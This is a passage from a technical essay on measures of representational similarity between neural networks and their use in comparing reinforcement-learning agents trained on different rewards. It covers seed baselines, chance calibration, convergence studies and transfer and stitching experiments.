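| PWCCA | Any invertible linear transformation of Y; reordering or uniform scaling of X | 0.992 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.985 |
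| Angular Procrustes | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling | 0.92 |
| RSA | Any change that preserves the ranking of pairs | 0.82 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Any change that preserves the k nearest neighbours | 0.4 for k = 1; 1 for k = 2 |

The nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 is affected by the goals because value changes faster near the goal. A middle cell's closest match in value is therefore the neighbouring cell farther from the goal, so the three middle cells have different nearest neighbours in A and B, while the two end cells have the same ones. With k = 2, every cell has the same neighbours in both agents. Five inputs are in any case too few to trust such a score.

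Ignoring the sign is often sensible in a hidden layer, because the next layer can reverse a unit's effect by reversing the sign of a weight. The value output has no later layer, and a high value means good for both agents, so a researcher can compare those outputs directly, without alignment, and will get −0.992.

### The seed baseline

A CKA of 0.9 between a key agent and a door agent suggests that the reward made a difference if two key agents usually score 0.98, but not if they also score about 0.9.

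No general threshold can replace this same-reward baseline. Cloos and colleagues started with random numbers and adjusted them until they scored as highly similar to recordings from monkeys' brains. As they did so, they checked how well a classifier could read the monkeys' task from the artificial data. For one set of recordings, the artificial data held most of this information at a score of under 0.5 on some measures, but only at almost 1 on others. With angular Procrustes, a score of about 0.5 was enough for one set of recordings, but another needed more than 0.8.

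A researcher measures the baseline for two rewards by training several agents on each and comparing every pair. Five key agents and five door agents give 25 pairs with different rewards and 20 with the same reward. Wijmans and colleagues made this comparison with PWCCA on agents sent to different household objects, and found no more difference between the groups than within them. Each agent appears in nine pairs, so the 45 scores are not independent and are weaker evidence than 45 separate experiments would be.

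Everything except the reward and the seed has to match across the agents. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 image classifiers with the same architecture but different learning rates, and the networks fell into five distinct clusters. They also found that wider networks resemble each other more than narrow ones do. If the door agents had a different learning rate from the key agents, a difference between the groups could come from the learning rate rather than the reward.

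The measures also differ in how well they match corresponding layers in networks that differ only in their random seed. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of ten layers each and, for each layer of one network, looked for the most similar layer in another. Linear CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, PWCCA 11.1% and mean canonical correlation 1.4%. The measures differed much less in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, where all of them matched layers better than chance.

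The subtraction strategy needs a measure that recognises equivalent networks and also responds to real changes. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested both on the language model BERT. They deleted the principal components of its last layer, smallest first, until the layer differed from the original by more than two training runs with different random seeds normally differ. They also trained a simple classifier on the layer to judge the sentiment of sentences. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletion, compared with 50% for guessing.

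| Measure | Components deleted before the change exceeded the seed baseline | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA thus did not detect the loss of most of the useful information. PWCCA looks best here, but it has the opposite weakness of being too sensitive to differences between random seeds. When Ding and colleagues compared layer 7 of two BERT networks trained from different seeds, PWCCA put the two layers farther apart than layer 7 was from any other layer in the same network. Seed noise that large can hide a real difference between two groups of agents, which limits what a null result like that of Wijmans and colleagues can show.

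Some variation between seeds, however, reflects real differences in behavior. Ding and colleagues also examined 100 copies of BERT that differed only in the seed for their final stage of training. The copies did about equally well on familiar examples, but their accuracy on one kind of unfamiliar example ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. All three measures partly tracked these differences, even though they were computed only on familiar examples. The rank correlations were 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. On a harder set of models and tests, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.25.

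Agents trained on the same reward may learn different goals, so the same-reward baseline may include differences in goals. If one cheese-trained agent learns to seek cheese and another learns to seek the corner, the difference between them counts towards the baseline. A key agent and a door agent might then differ by no more than the baseline, even though their goals are different. Checking how each agent behaves when the objects move would help researchers avoid pooling agents with different goals.

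### Correcting for width and for the best pair of layers

Similarity scores are also often well above zero even for unrelated networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis: An Aristotelian View* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why such networks can appear similar.

Wider layers get higher CKA scores by chance. Even if two layers have completely independent random activations, their units will correlate slightly in any finite sample, and CKA adds up all the squared correlations. For independent Gaussian activations in two layers of d units, the expected score on n pictures is roughly d/(n + d), so two unrelated layers of 256 units would score about 0.34 on 500 pictures and about 0.05 on 5,000. Trained layers usually concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers this chance score. The nearest-neighbour score expected by chance is k/(n − 1)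 for k neighbours, which doesn't depend on width and is only 0.02 for ten neighbours and 500 pictures.

Gröger and colleagues estimate the floor by shuffling. They randomly reorder the rows of Y, so that each picture's activations in one network now sit beside those for an unrelated picture in the other, and recompute the score. Repeating this 200 times shows which scores arise by chance. They take the threshold τ that chance exceeds at most 5% of the time and rescale the observed score s:

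$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

The highest possible score, s_max, is usually 1. If τ is 0.35, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.38, and a raw score of 0.3 becomes 0.

The other reason is that researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances to find a high score by luck. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers of one network, recompute all 144 scores and keep the largest. They repeat this over many shuffles and compare the observed maximum with the resulting distribution. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum isn't enough, because the largest of many chance results still tends to be high. With this correction, most of the apparent convergence in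 global geometry between image and language models disappeared, but the agreement between their nearest neighbours remained.

The seed baseline is still needed when scores are calibrated. Shuffling tests whether two networks have anything in common, which two agents trained in the same maze almost certainly do, while the seed baseline tests whether agents with different rewards have less in common than agents with the same reward. If all the agents have the same architecture and see the same pictures, width raises the scores for both same-reward and different-reward pairs, and comparing them is still informative without calibration. Calibration matters more when the layers differ in width or when the researcher reports the best of many pairs.

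The shuffling test assumes that any reordering of the inputs is equally likely if the networks are unrelated. In maze data, consecutive frames from a single run break this assumption because they look alike. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data, which here could mean keeping each run intact and swapping whole runs of equal length.

### Small features can matter as much as large ones

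The subtraction strategy expects two agents to share a great deal and differ in a little. Suppose 95% of the variance in each agent's layer lies along a shared direction, and 5% lies along a direction specific to its reward, with no correlation between the two agents. Cloos and colleagues derived how the scores behave when one principal component k changes like this and everything else stays the same:

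$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}, \qquad \mathrm{NBS} \approx \frac{\sum_{i\neq k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

For the two agents, CKA is 0.95² / (0.95² + 0.05²), or about 0.997, so the part specific to the reward barely affects the score. NBS is 0.95. Angular Procrustes is 0.80, because the arccosine is very steep near a perfect score and magnifies small departures from it. Mean canonical correlation is 0.5, because one direction matches perfectly, the other doesn't match at all, and both count equally.

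A feature can explain little of the variance in a network's representations and still determine half of its outputs. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small supervised networks on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Each network had to report an easy feature, the value of a single entry, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature determined exactly one output. But in the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, according to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

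The gap arises partly because networks learn the easy feature first, and its share of the variance keeps growing while they learn the hard one. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it. Most of the rest arises because a hard feature can be computed in several ways. For example, to detect that exactly one of two inputs is on, a network can check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or it can check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". These methods produce different patterns of activation, so the variance is spread over several directions, which may differ between networks. Similar biases appeared in other architectures and with other training methods, though some combinations weakened or reversed them.

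The bias distorts comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature with networks trained on only one of them. The two-feature networks looked very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only ones, even though they computed both features equally well. The hard-only networks didn't look especially similar even to each other. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard features resembled networks trained on easier features more than they resembled other networks trained on the same hard features.

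This causes two problems for the subtraction strategy. If the position of the walls is easy to compute and the part specific to the reward is hard, two agents with different goals will score as nearly identical. And if agents with the same reward compute the hard part by different methods, they will also differ from each other, so the seed baseline will hide the difference a researcher is looking for.

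In one experiment, monkeys watched coloured moving dots and judged either their colour or their motion, depending on a cue. Cloos and colleagues produced artificial data whose CKA with recordings from these monkeys was close to 1, but a classifier identified the cued task less accurately from the artificial data than from the recordings. The missing information was about what the animal was supposed to do, which is the kind of information a search for goals should recover.

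### When equal functions have unequal representations

A low score can also mislead. Suppose a layer has two independent units with equal variance, and the next layer adds them. Multiplying one unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the sum unchanged. That unit now accounts for 99% of the layer's variance instead of half, and linear CKA between the old layer and the new one is only 0.71, while canonical correlation still gives a perfect score.

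Braun and colleagues worked out how far this freedom extends in two-layer linear networks, which compute

$$\hat{y} = W_2W_1x$$

Braun and colleagues derived a formula for all pairs of weight matrices that fit a given set of training data as well as possible. Most of these solutions place few restrictions on the hidden layer W₁x. In a task about a hierarchy of categories, they chose weights that solved the task perfectly while the hidden representations of the items formed the shape of an elephant. The similarities between items then reflected the elephant rather than the hierarchy. Such a representation is task-agnostic, since the task doesn't determine which inputs have similar representations.

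Among these solutions there is a small group whose hidden layer does reflect the task. They minimise

$$\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2$$

where X now holds the training inputs as columns. This is the total size of the hidden activations and the output weights. Solutions in this group can still differ by a rotation, but a rotation doesn't change the similarities between inputs, so any two have identical similarity matrices. Minimising the size of both weight matrices instead also leaves only one similarity matrix, though usually a different one. In the example with two units, the multiplication by 10 raises the combined size of the weights, so a network under pressure to keep its weights small would not settle there.

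Similarity between representations therefore reflects similarity in function when both networks have minimised the same quantity. Braun and colleagues found that a network must do this to resist random noise in its weights, because the average error under such noise grows with exactly the sum above. Training that favours small weights could have a similar effect. Performing well on new data and resisting noise in the inputs don't require it. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's, the type of solution affected the result more than whether the networks computed the same function.

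The same freedom exists in ordinary, nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained a network of 1,024 ReLU units to classify handwritten digits, starting from small weights, and its hidden layer reflected the digit classes. They then altered the weights until the hidden activations looked like a picture of two elephants, while every predicted class in the training set stayed the same. This required a special optimisation procedure, so the result doesn't show that training usually produces such representations, only that they are possible. Agents compared using the subtraction strategy should therefore have the same scale of starting weights and the same penalty on large weights.

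A symmetry in the environment can produce unequal representations even without such intervention. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four units that encode a direction on a circle. Each unit responds most strongly to its own preferred direction, and the four preferences are 90° apart. Rotating all four preferences by the same angle does not affect how well a later layer can read the direction, but it changes which directions have similar activation patterns. If the preferences point exactly north, east, south and west, those four directions produce patterns with no overlap. After a 45° rotation, the patterns for neighbouring directions overlap by half of the maximum, and the linear CKA between the two codes on these four inputs is 0.82.

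An agent that tracks its own heading could use either code, and the choice might depend only on the seed. Someone who compared only one key agent with one door agent could mistake this difference for an effect of the reward. Including enough same-reward pairs would prevent this mistake, because the same variation would appear in the baseline. If the environment favours certain directions, for instance because all its corridors run north to south or east to west, one code may be more useful than the other.

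### Choosing a measure for a small difference

Linear CKA and RSA are the measures most likely to hide a small goal-related difference. CKA is good at finding corresponding layers and confirming that two agents share their largest features, but a score of 0.99 is no evidence that they have the same goal. Under RSA, Lampinen and colleagues' networks that had learned two features looked like networks that had learned only the easy one.

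Procrustes distance is the best single choice on present evidence. It is sensitive to smaller components than CKA is, and less affected by seed noise than PWCCA. In Ding and colleagues' language tests, it had the highest average correlation with differences in function, by a small margin (0.58, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA). When Cloos and colleagues optimised two scores at once, they found that a high angular Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but a high CKA was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores.

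Canonical correlation gives the most weight to directions with little variance, so it is worth adding if the researcher can train agents on many seeds and compare them on far more inputs than units. A nearest-neighbour score might also help if the shared features sort the inputs into tight clusters. Those features barely vary within a cluster, so smaller ones determine which inputs are closest. None of the experiments above tested this on reward-trained agents.

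The inputs may matter as much as the measure. If the 500 pictures show 500 different mazes, the walls will probably dominate the variance in both agents, and CKA will mostly compare how they represent walls. If the pictures show one maze with the key and the door in 500 different arrangements, the walls contribute nothing, because subtracting the mean of each column removes whatever is constant. Nearly all of the variance then comes from what the agents represent about the key and the door, and even CKA could detect a difference there.

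## Evidence that networks with different objectives converge

Premise 1 of the subtraction strategy is that agents trained in the same environment learn matching features of it, whatever their reward. Most of the evidence comes from networks trained to predict something, such as the next word of a text or the answer to a geometry question, rather than from agents trained on rewards. It is still useful because researchers can change what a network is trained to predict while keeping everything else the same.

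### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained with different objectives, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on the same statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph of an apple and a sentence about that apple are like two of its shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should represent the apple in the same way.

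Huh and colleagues compared 78 image models with various architectures, objectives and training data. Models that adapted well to many new visual tasks resembled each other more than models that adapted badly. They also gave image models pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions, then checked whether the pictures an image model placed closest together had captions that a language model also placed closest together. The overlap was greater for language models that were better at predicting text, but it reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chance would give about 0.01 for ten neighbours and 1,024 pictures, so the models had something in common. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

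Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of this convergence. First, a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best representation for its objective. Second, deep networks favour simple fits to their data, which further narrows the range of representations they are likely to learn. The third cause, the number of tasks, matters most for the subtraction strategy. They argue that there are "fewer representations that are competent for N tasks" than for a smaller number, so each new task rules out some of the remaining representations.

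Navigation in an open field shows how networks with different objectives could converge. An agent that needs only its distance from one landmark can treat every point on a circle around that landmark alike. If it needs its distances from two landmarks, it can confuse at most two points, and distances from three landmarks that are not in a line determine its position exactly.

By the same argument, there is little reason to expect a network trained on a single task, such as an agent rewarded only for reaching a key, to converge with others. Huh and colleagues accept this, and say that special-purpose systems may rely on shortcuts that have little to do with reality. One of their results may be an example. CLIP, an image model trained with captions, matched language models better than other image models did, but the match worsened after CLIP was trained further to sort pictures into fixed categories.

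The most exact part of the case for convergence concerns an idealised network that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Its similarity score for observations a and b approaches, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

where P(a,b) is the probability that both occur within a short window. If pictures and sentences are both one-to-one records of the same events, these probabilities are equal for the two kinds of data, and so are the ideal similarities.

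For agents, however, the probabilities depend on where they walk. Suppose two squares of a maze each make up 10% of what the key agent sees and 10% of what the door agent sees. The key agent often walks from one to the other, so P(a,b) is 3% and the score is log 3, or about 1.1. The door agent rarely does, so P(a,b) is 0.5% and the score is about −0.7. Two ideal learners would then differ in whether they represent the squares as similar, although the maze is the same.

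### What later measurements left standing

Gröger and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 204 pairs of image and language models, using the calibration described in the last section. With calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while the one for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are.

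You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. They built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, they joined all the inputs into a single tree with the smallest possible total length, then counted the links that two networks' trees shared. On the same 204 pairs, this overlap also remained after calibration and generally rose with capability. Its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968.

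They then required the distances to agree as well, by giving each shared link a weight

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_X - \log d_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

where d_X and d_Y are the link's length in each network after rescaling, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length cuts a link's weight to about 0.39. The average score fell to 39% of its unweighted level for neighbours and 35% for trees. At τ = 0.01, where a difference of 1% has about the same effect, both were below 6%. Some drop was inevitable, because the weights can only lower a score. The more informative result is that the rise with capability also flattened.

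If two networks represent the same inputs as related but place them at different distances from each other, the matching step in the subtraction strategy can't align them exactly with a rotation and uniform scaling. Some difference will remain after subtraction even if the networks have the same goals. Image and language models are an extreme case, though, and two agents with the same architecture that receive the same images may have more similar representations.

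### One world, seven tasks

The closest controlled test of premise 1 uses different tasks about the same world. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) uses the map positions of 5,075 real cities, each named with a random number. Small six-layer transformers learned to answer questions about the cities, such as the distance between city 865 and city 4879. The other tasks were to find a triangle's area, an angle, a compass direction, or a polygon's perimeter, and to tell whether a city lay inside the outline of several others or whether two line segments crossed. The networks never saw coordinates, and the names gave no clue to a city's location.

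Networks trained on a single task learned six of the seven tasks, and for all six a linear formula could accurately recover the cities' coordinates from the activations. The networks thus contained much the same information about the world, but its arrangement differed. The cities formed threads in distance networks, a sheet in angle networks, and clusters in compass networks. Some pairs of single-task networks had a CKA of only 0.48, and the distance networks differed most from the rest. The arrangement settled within about the first 15% of training, while accuracy continued to improve, so longer training would probably not have made these networks' arrangements more similar.

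Training on two tasks at once made the networks much more alike:

| Networks compared | CKA |
|---|---|
| One task each, different tasks | as low as 0.48 |
| Two tasks each, different combinations | above 0.84 |
| Two tasks each, same combination, different seeds | at least 0.89 |
| Two or three tasks each, none in common (average) | about 0.85 |

The last row is the most important because it rules out that the networks were alike only because they shared a task. The average levelled off at two tasks in layers 4 to 6 but kept rising with a third task in layer 3. Independent random activations with the same number of units and cities would score about 0.05, so chance cannot explain scores this high.

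Park trained every network on 42 million examples in total, including repeats, so the two-task networks practised each task half as much as the single-task networks. Accuracy was high in both groups. The remaining difference is that the two-task networks saw twice as many distinct examples, because each task had a million of its own. Training single-task networks on two million distinct examples would show whether this matters.

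Park found that even networks trained on the same single task varied substantially between seeds, which complicates the single-task result, although the differences between tasks were still clear. Training on a second task reduced the variation between seeds too. That is as encouraging for the subtraction strategy as the rise in similarity across tasks, because small differences between agents are easier to detect when seeds vary less. But Park used only three seeds per combination, and CKA can overlook small features. The scores of about 0.85 may mostly reflect agreement about the two axes of the map, so the networks could still differ in ways specific to each task.

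Networks trained only on the crossing task failed to learn it. Their accuracy stayed near chance and their coordinates never became readable, so their CKA with other networks was near zero. Networks did learn crossing when they were trained on it together with any other task. Park suggests that the other task supplies the coordinates that crossing needs. An agent with a difficult reward might fail in the same way, and the failure would look like a large difference in representation. Researchers should therefore check that agents are competent before comparing them.

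A shared map also did not guarantee that further training would add new knowledge to it. Park trained a network on all seven tasks, then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis, through further training on one or two tasks. Training on angles let the network use the new cities in every task, while training on distances let it use them only for distances. Training on distances together with another task often gave worse results than training on the better of the two alone, even in a network with about four times as many parameters. A formula fitted to the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much when the further training included distances as when it did not. A network trained with Atlantis from the start placed the new cities correctly, so their location did not cause the errors.

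Park calls distance a "divergent" task, meaning that networks trained only on distance are unlike those trained on other single tasks, and suggests that training on it stores new cities outside the shared map. The mechanism is unknown. If it also operates in agents, it would affect the design that copies a key agent and retrains the copy on the door. Anything the copy learned about the maze during retraining might be stored outside the map it inherited, and subtraction would then include it in the goal.

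### Forty-eight networks that barely converged

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, found far less agreement among networks trained on permutations, which are orderings of the numbers from 1 to n. They trained 48 small transformers, using three seeds for each of 16 properties. Each network reported one property, such as the number of descents (places where a number is followed by a smaller one) or fixed points (numbers in their own position). Mean CKA was 0.14 for the eight pairs of properties with a direct mathematical relation and 0.09 for the other 112 pairs. Shuffling the property labels produced a gap this large only 1.5% of the time, so the relation probably had an effect. But both means are close to the 0.06 expected from independent random activations of the same width. The means cover only pairs of different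 properties, so they don't show how similar networks trained on the same property from different seeds would be.

Meng and colleagues also found similarity that the ordinary comparison had missed. The number of recoils in a permutation is the number of descents in its inverse, which lists the position of each number. For example, 3, 1, 4, 2 has two descents, so its inverse, 2, 4, 1, 3, has two recoils. CKA was higher when the descents network received a permutation and the recoils network received its inverse than when both received the same permutation. The correct transformation increased CKA for all eight relations.

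The two agents in the last section's five-cell corridor are related in the same way. Their value outputs are nearly opposite on the same inputs, but identical if one agent receives the mirror image of the corridor. So when agents perform the same computation relative to different targets, part of a residue may come from showing them the same scene.

Training on more properties raised the scores in this world too, but from a very different starting point and to a very different level than in the other world. Networks trained on four properties each, with none in common and no direct relations between the two sets, had a mean CKA of 0.29. When one, two and four related pairs linked the sets, the means were 0.28, 0.27 and 0.36, which showed no clear trend.

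The structure of the two worlds probably explains much of the gap. All of Park's tasks depend on the same two coordinates, and answering questions about thousands of pairs of cities requires both. A permutation of 30 numbers has no such short description, and a network can count its fixed points without representing its descents. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues that convergence depends on whether the tasks together span the space underlying the data. Even a single geometry task may come close to spanning that space, but four properties of a permutation do not come close for permutations.

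Results from linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a quantity from activations, support this explanation. Meng and colleagues used them to predict properties that a network had not been trained on. The probes explained 21% of the variance in networks trained on one property, about the same as in untrained networks, and 31% in networks trained on eight. Training a network on one property apparently added little information about the others.

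Part of the gap may also come from which layer and position each study recorded. Park recorded the fifth of six layers at the name of the city. Meng and colleagues recorded the last layer just before the name of the property. In a standard language-model transformer, the last layer's output at a position is used only to predict the next symbol, and for a single-property network that symbol is always the same. Training would therefore do little to make this output contain information about the permutation, and earlier layers might have matched more closely across networks.

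Meng and colleagues also trained each network on fewer examples, about 1.3 million compared with Park's 42 million. If arrangements take as long to settle in the permutation networks as they did for the cities, those networks were not trained for long enough. Neither study distinguishes between these explanations.

In a maze, the agent's position has two coordinates, like a city's, and most rewards will depend on it. The positions of keys, doors and other objects can vary independently, like properties of a permutation, and each reward may need only a few of them. Agents trained on different rewards might therefore represent their own position in similar ways but differ in which objects they represent.

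### Learned world models with a shared objective

In robotics and reinforcement learning, a world model is often a separate network trained to predict how a scene will change after an action. Li, Ma and colleagues tested whether such networks converge when they receive different visual features in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026). Each world model had a fixed image network, which turned video frames into features, and a trainable six-layer predictor, which forecast the next frame's features from recent frames and actions. Only the image network varied. Six of the seven image networks were transformers from the DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE families, and the other was ResNet, an older convolutional design. The five simulated environments included a maze, a block to push and a rope.

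Li and colleagues compared the predictors' hidden layers with those of one reference predictor, which they chose because it planned well. During the first ten passes through the data, the predictors that used SigLIP and MAE came to share more nearest neighbours with the reference in most environments. Similarity between the image networks does not fully explain this increase, because similarity between models usually fell when the features entered the predictor, then often rose with training, even where the predictors became less like their own image networks. After ten passes, similarity no longer rose steadily.

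The ResNet predictor stayed unlike the reference throughout. Li and colleagues attribute this to its architecture, but it was also a poor world model. In an environment where the agent has to get past a wall, planning succeeded in 30% of trials with the ResNet predictor and 90% with the reference. Its low similarity could reflect how little it had learned.

The researchers also tested stitching, which joins the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another through a small trained adapter. In the maze, a DINOv2 and SigLIP combination succeeded in 90% of trials, while each original succeeded in all of them. In the wall environment, the same combination succeeded in 62% of trials, compared with 90% and 86% for the originals, and combinations that began with MAE layers almost always failed. The models therefore shared some usable structure, but the amount depended on the environment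 and on the quality of both models.

All these models had the same objective, so the experiment does not test whether different objectives lead to the same representation. None of them learned from reward, and the planner received its goal, as a picture, only after training. The result is most relevant to agents that contain a separately trained predictor. If two such agents train their predictors on the same data, a difference in reward cannot affect the predictors. Agents that learn a policy directly from different rewards have no shared objective to make their features similar.

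### From prediction to reward

Convergence appears to need many tasks, or at least tasks that together require most of the information about the world. The subtraction strategy usually compares agents with one reward each. Park's single-task networks had a broader task than such agents, since a distance network had to handle any city as the target. By contrast, a value function for reaching a key in an open room depends only on the distance to that key. If networks with thousands of targets could still differ enough to give a CKA of 0.48, there is even less reason to expect agents with one target each to represent the world in the same way.

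Reward-trained agents also learn under conditions that make convergence harder. In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the training data, and the network's behavior did not affect it. An agent gathers its own data, so agents trained on different rewards also learn from different data. Park's networks received a correct answer with every example, but an agent may go many steps without a reward, and rare rewards can leave its features almost unchanged.

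In other ways, agents are more likely than Park's networks to have similar representations. A city's name doesn't indicate its location, so any common arrangement in Park's networks had to come from training. A picture of a maze already shows where the walls are, and even an untrained network will tend to give similar activations to similar pictures. This may explain part of the similarity among the navigation agents that Wijmans and colleagues compared, in which agents trained to find different objects differed no more than agents trained to find the same object. Comparing untrained copies of those agents would measure how much it explains. Agents can also start from the same random weights, which may lead them to similar arrangements.

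Park's results suggest a design between training each agent on one reward and training it on many. Each agent could learn several targets, receive the current one as an input, and share all but one target with the other agents. For example, one agent might learn to reach a lamp, a chair and the key, and another the lamp, the chair and the door. The shared targets would push both agents to represent more of the maze, and their training would differ only in the key and the door. However, the experiment would not show how an agent trained on a single reward stores its goal.

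## Probing, transfer and stitching between agents

A similarity score compares whole layers, so it doesn't show which facts two agents have in common or whether one could use what the other has learned. Probes, frozen transfer and stitching test both more directly.

If a probe trained on one layer can find the key in new pictures, that layer contains the key's position, though the agent may never use it. In frozen transfer, a researcher copies the key agent's early layers, keeps them fixed, and trains new later layers to reach the door. If this agent learns faster than one trained from scratch, the copied layers contain something useful for reaching the door. Stitching joins the key agent's early layers to the door agent's late layers without further training. If the combined agent reaches the door, the two networks store the relevant information in compatible formats. If it doesn't, the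 early layers may still contain the information in a format the late layers can't use.

### Navigation agents in the same rooms

The experiment by Wijmans and colleagues appears to be the earliest close match to the subtraction strategy. Their agents moved through 3D scans of real rooms, looking for a named object such as a fridge. An agent earned a small reward whenever it shortened the walk to the object, and up to 1 for stopping with a good view of it. The researchers randomly split the target objects into two halves, trained several agents on each half, and repeated this for three splits. The rooms, actions and form of the reward stayed the same, so only the set of targets differed.

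Differences in the visual layers across targets were no larger than the seed baseline, as measured by projection-weighted canonical correlation. This held in four more environments and with a second type of image network. Wijmans and colleagues then froze the visual layers of agents trained on one half of the objects and trained a new policy on the other half. Over five seeds, these agents reached a good average reward in fewer rounds of training than agents trained from scratch. Continuing to train the old policy worked even better, so some general navigation skill also carried over.

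However, the researchers compared only the visual encoder, which turns each picture into 256 numbers. The target was a separate vector of 128 numbers. This vector and the encoder's output both went into a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. For any given picture, the encoder's output is therefore the same whether the agent is looking for the fridge or a chair. The encoder could have become better at recognising the objects in its own half, but the researchers found no sign of that. The agent's current goal could only be in the target vector or the layers after it, which they did not compare.

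The encoder may not contain much of the world model either. In another experiment, the agents had to reach a given point in one of six versions of the same apartment, which differed in how the furniture was arranged. The visual layers of agents trained on three of the versions differed from those of agents trained on the other three by no more than the seed baseline, and the layers again transferred. The agents therefore seem to have learned similar ways of processing images, but not necessarily a shared map of the apartment. If the encoders had stored the layouts they were trained on, this comparison might have revealed it, although the measure is noisy.

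Frozen transfer can also succeed because the layers trained on top can learn the task even if the frozen layers have learned nothing useful. Wijmans and colleagues gave the visual encoder about 80% of the network's learnable parameters because, with a smaller share, the remaining layers could learn the task on top of a frozen encoder with random weights. Researchers should therefore check that frozen layers with random weights do worse than the transferred ones.

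*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022) examined the recurrent layer in similar agents. Information about the target was concentrated in about 50 of the layer's 512 units in agents sent to find an object, and in only 5 in agents sent to a given point. The object-seeking agents' recurrent layer also encoded which places they could reach and which they had already visited. Comparing agents with different targets would be more informative in this layer than in the visual encoder, because it holds information about both the world and the target.

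### A maze where features did not transfer

Frozen features transferred much less well in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miahi and colleagues, 2022). Its agents were also more like the key and door agents. Each learned to reach one fixed square in a 15×15 maze from a picture that showed the agent's position but not the goal, so the network had to store the goal's location in its weights.

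As soon as an agent had finished 100 runs in a row within 100 steps each, the researchers saved its early layers and froze them. They then trained a new value network on top for each of the 173 possible goal squares, including the original one. With 30 variants of the agent and five training runs of each, this gave 25,950 combinations of representation and goal.

With ordinary ReLU units and no extra training tasks, agents using the frozen features did worse on average than agents that learned the new goal from scratch. Wang and colleagues also ranked the goals by similarity to the original, using a measure based on how the agent can move, so two squares on either side of a wall may count as far apart. Many ReLU representations did very well on the most similar goals. But on the least similar ones they did much worse than learning from scratch, and almost as badly as feeding the raw picture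 to the value network.

This pattern suggests that the original goal shaped the features as well as the layers that turned them into values. Much of what each agent had learned about the maze would be in a form that suited its own target, so comparing two such agents at this layer would probably not reveal a shared map plus a separate goal.

The new value network also had to be nonlinear. With a linear one, which computes each action's value as a weighted sum of the frozen features, no representation beat learning from scratch, not even those trained with extra tasks. The theory of temporal-difference features usually assumes such a linear output, so it may underestimate what a network's later layers can do with its features.

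Two changes to the original agents improved transfer. One was to replace the ReLU units with fuzzy tiling, a sparse activation function that divides the range from −2 to 2 into 20 bins. Each of the layer's 32 numbers becomes 20 units, one per bin, and only the units for the number's own bin and nearby bins are active. Almost all of these representations beat learning from scratch and did about equally well on near and distant goals, even without extra tasks. A ReLU layer with the same 640 units behaved much like the small ReLU layer, so width doesn't explain the improvement. Because the sparse layer still computes its 640 outputs from 32 numbers, the format of the information seems to matter as well as its content.

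The other change was to add an auxiliary task, an extra prediction that the network learns alongside its main task. For ReLU networks, the best auxiliary task was learning the values of five additional goals, one in each corner of the maze and one in the centre. Predicting the immediate reward or reconstructing the picture generally didn't help. Predicting successor features gave some of the best results with sparse units and some of the worst with ReLU units, so no auxiliary task was reliably good.

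### Why the two studies disagree

| | Wijmans and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Targets per agent | Half of the target objects | One square |
| How the agent receives its goal | As a separate input after the visual encoder | Only through the reward, so the weights must store it |
| Frozen layers | The visual encoder | Everything before the value network |
| Learning method | PPO, which adjusts the policy directly | DQN, which learns the value of each action |
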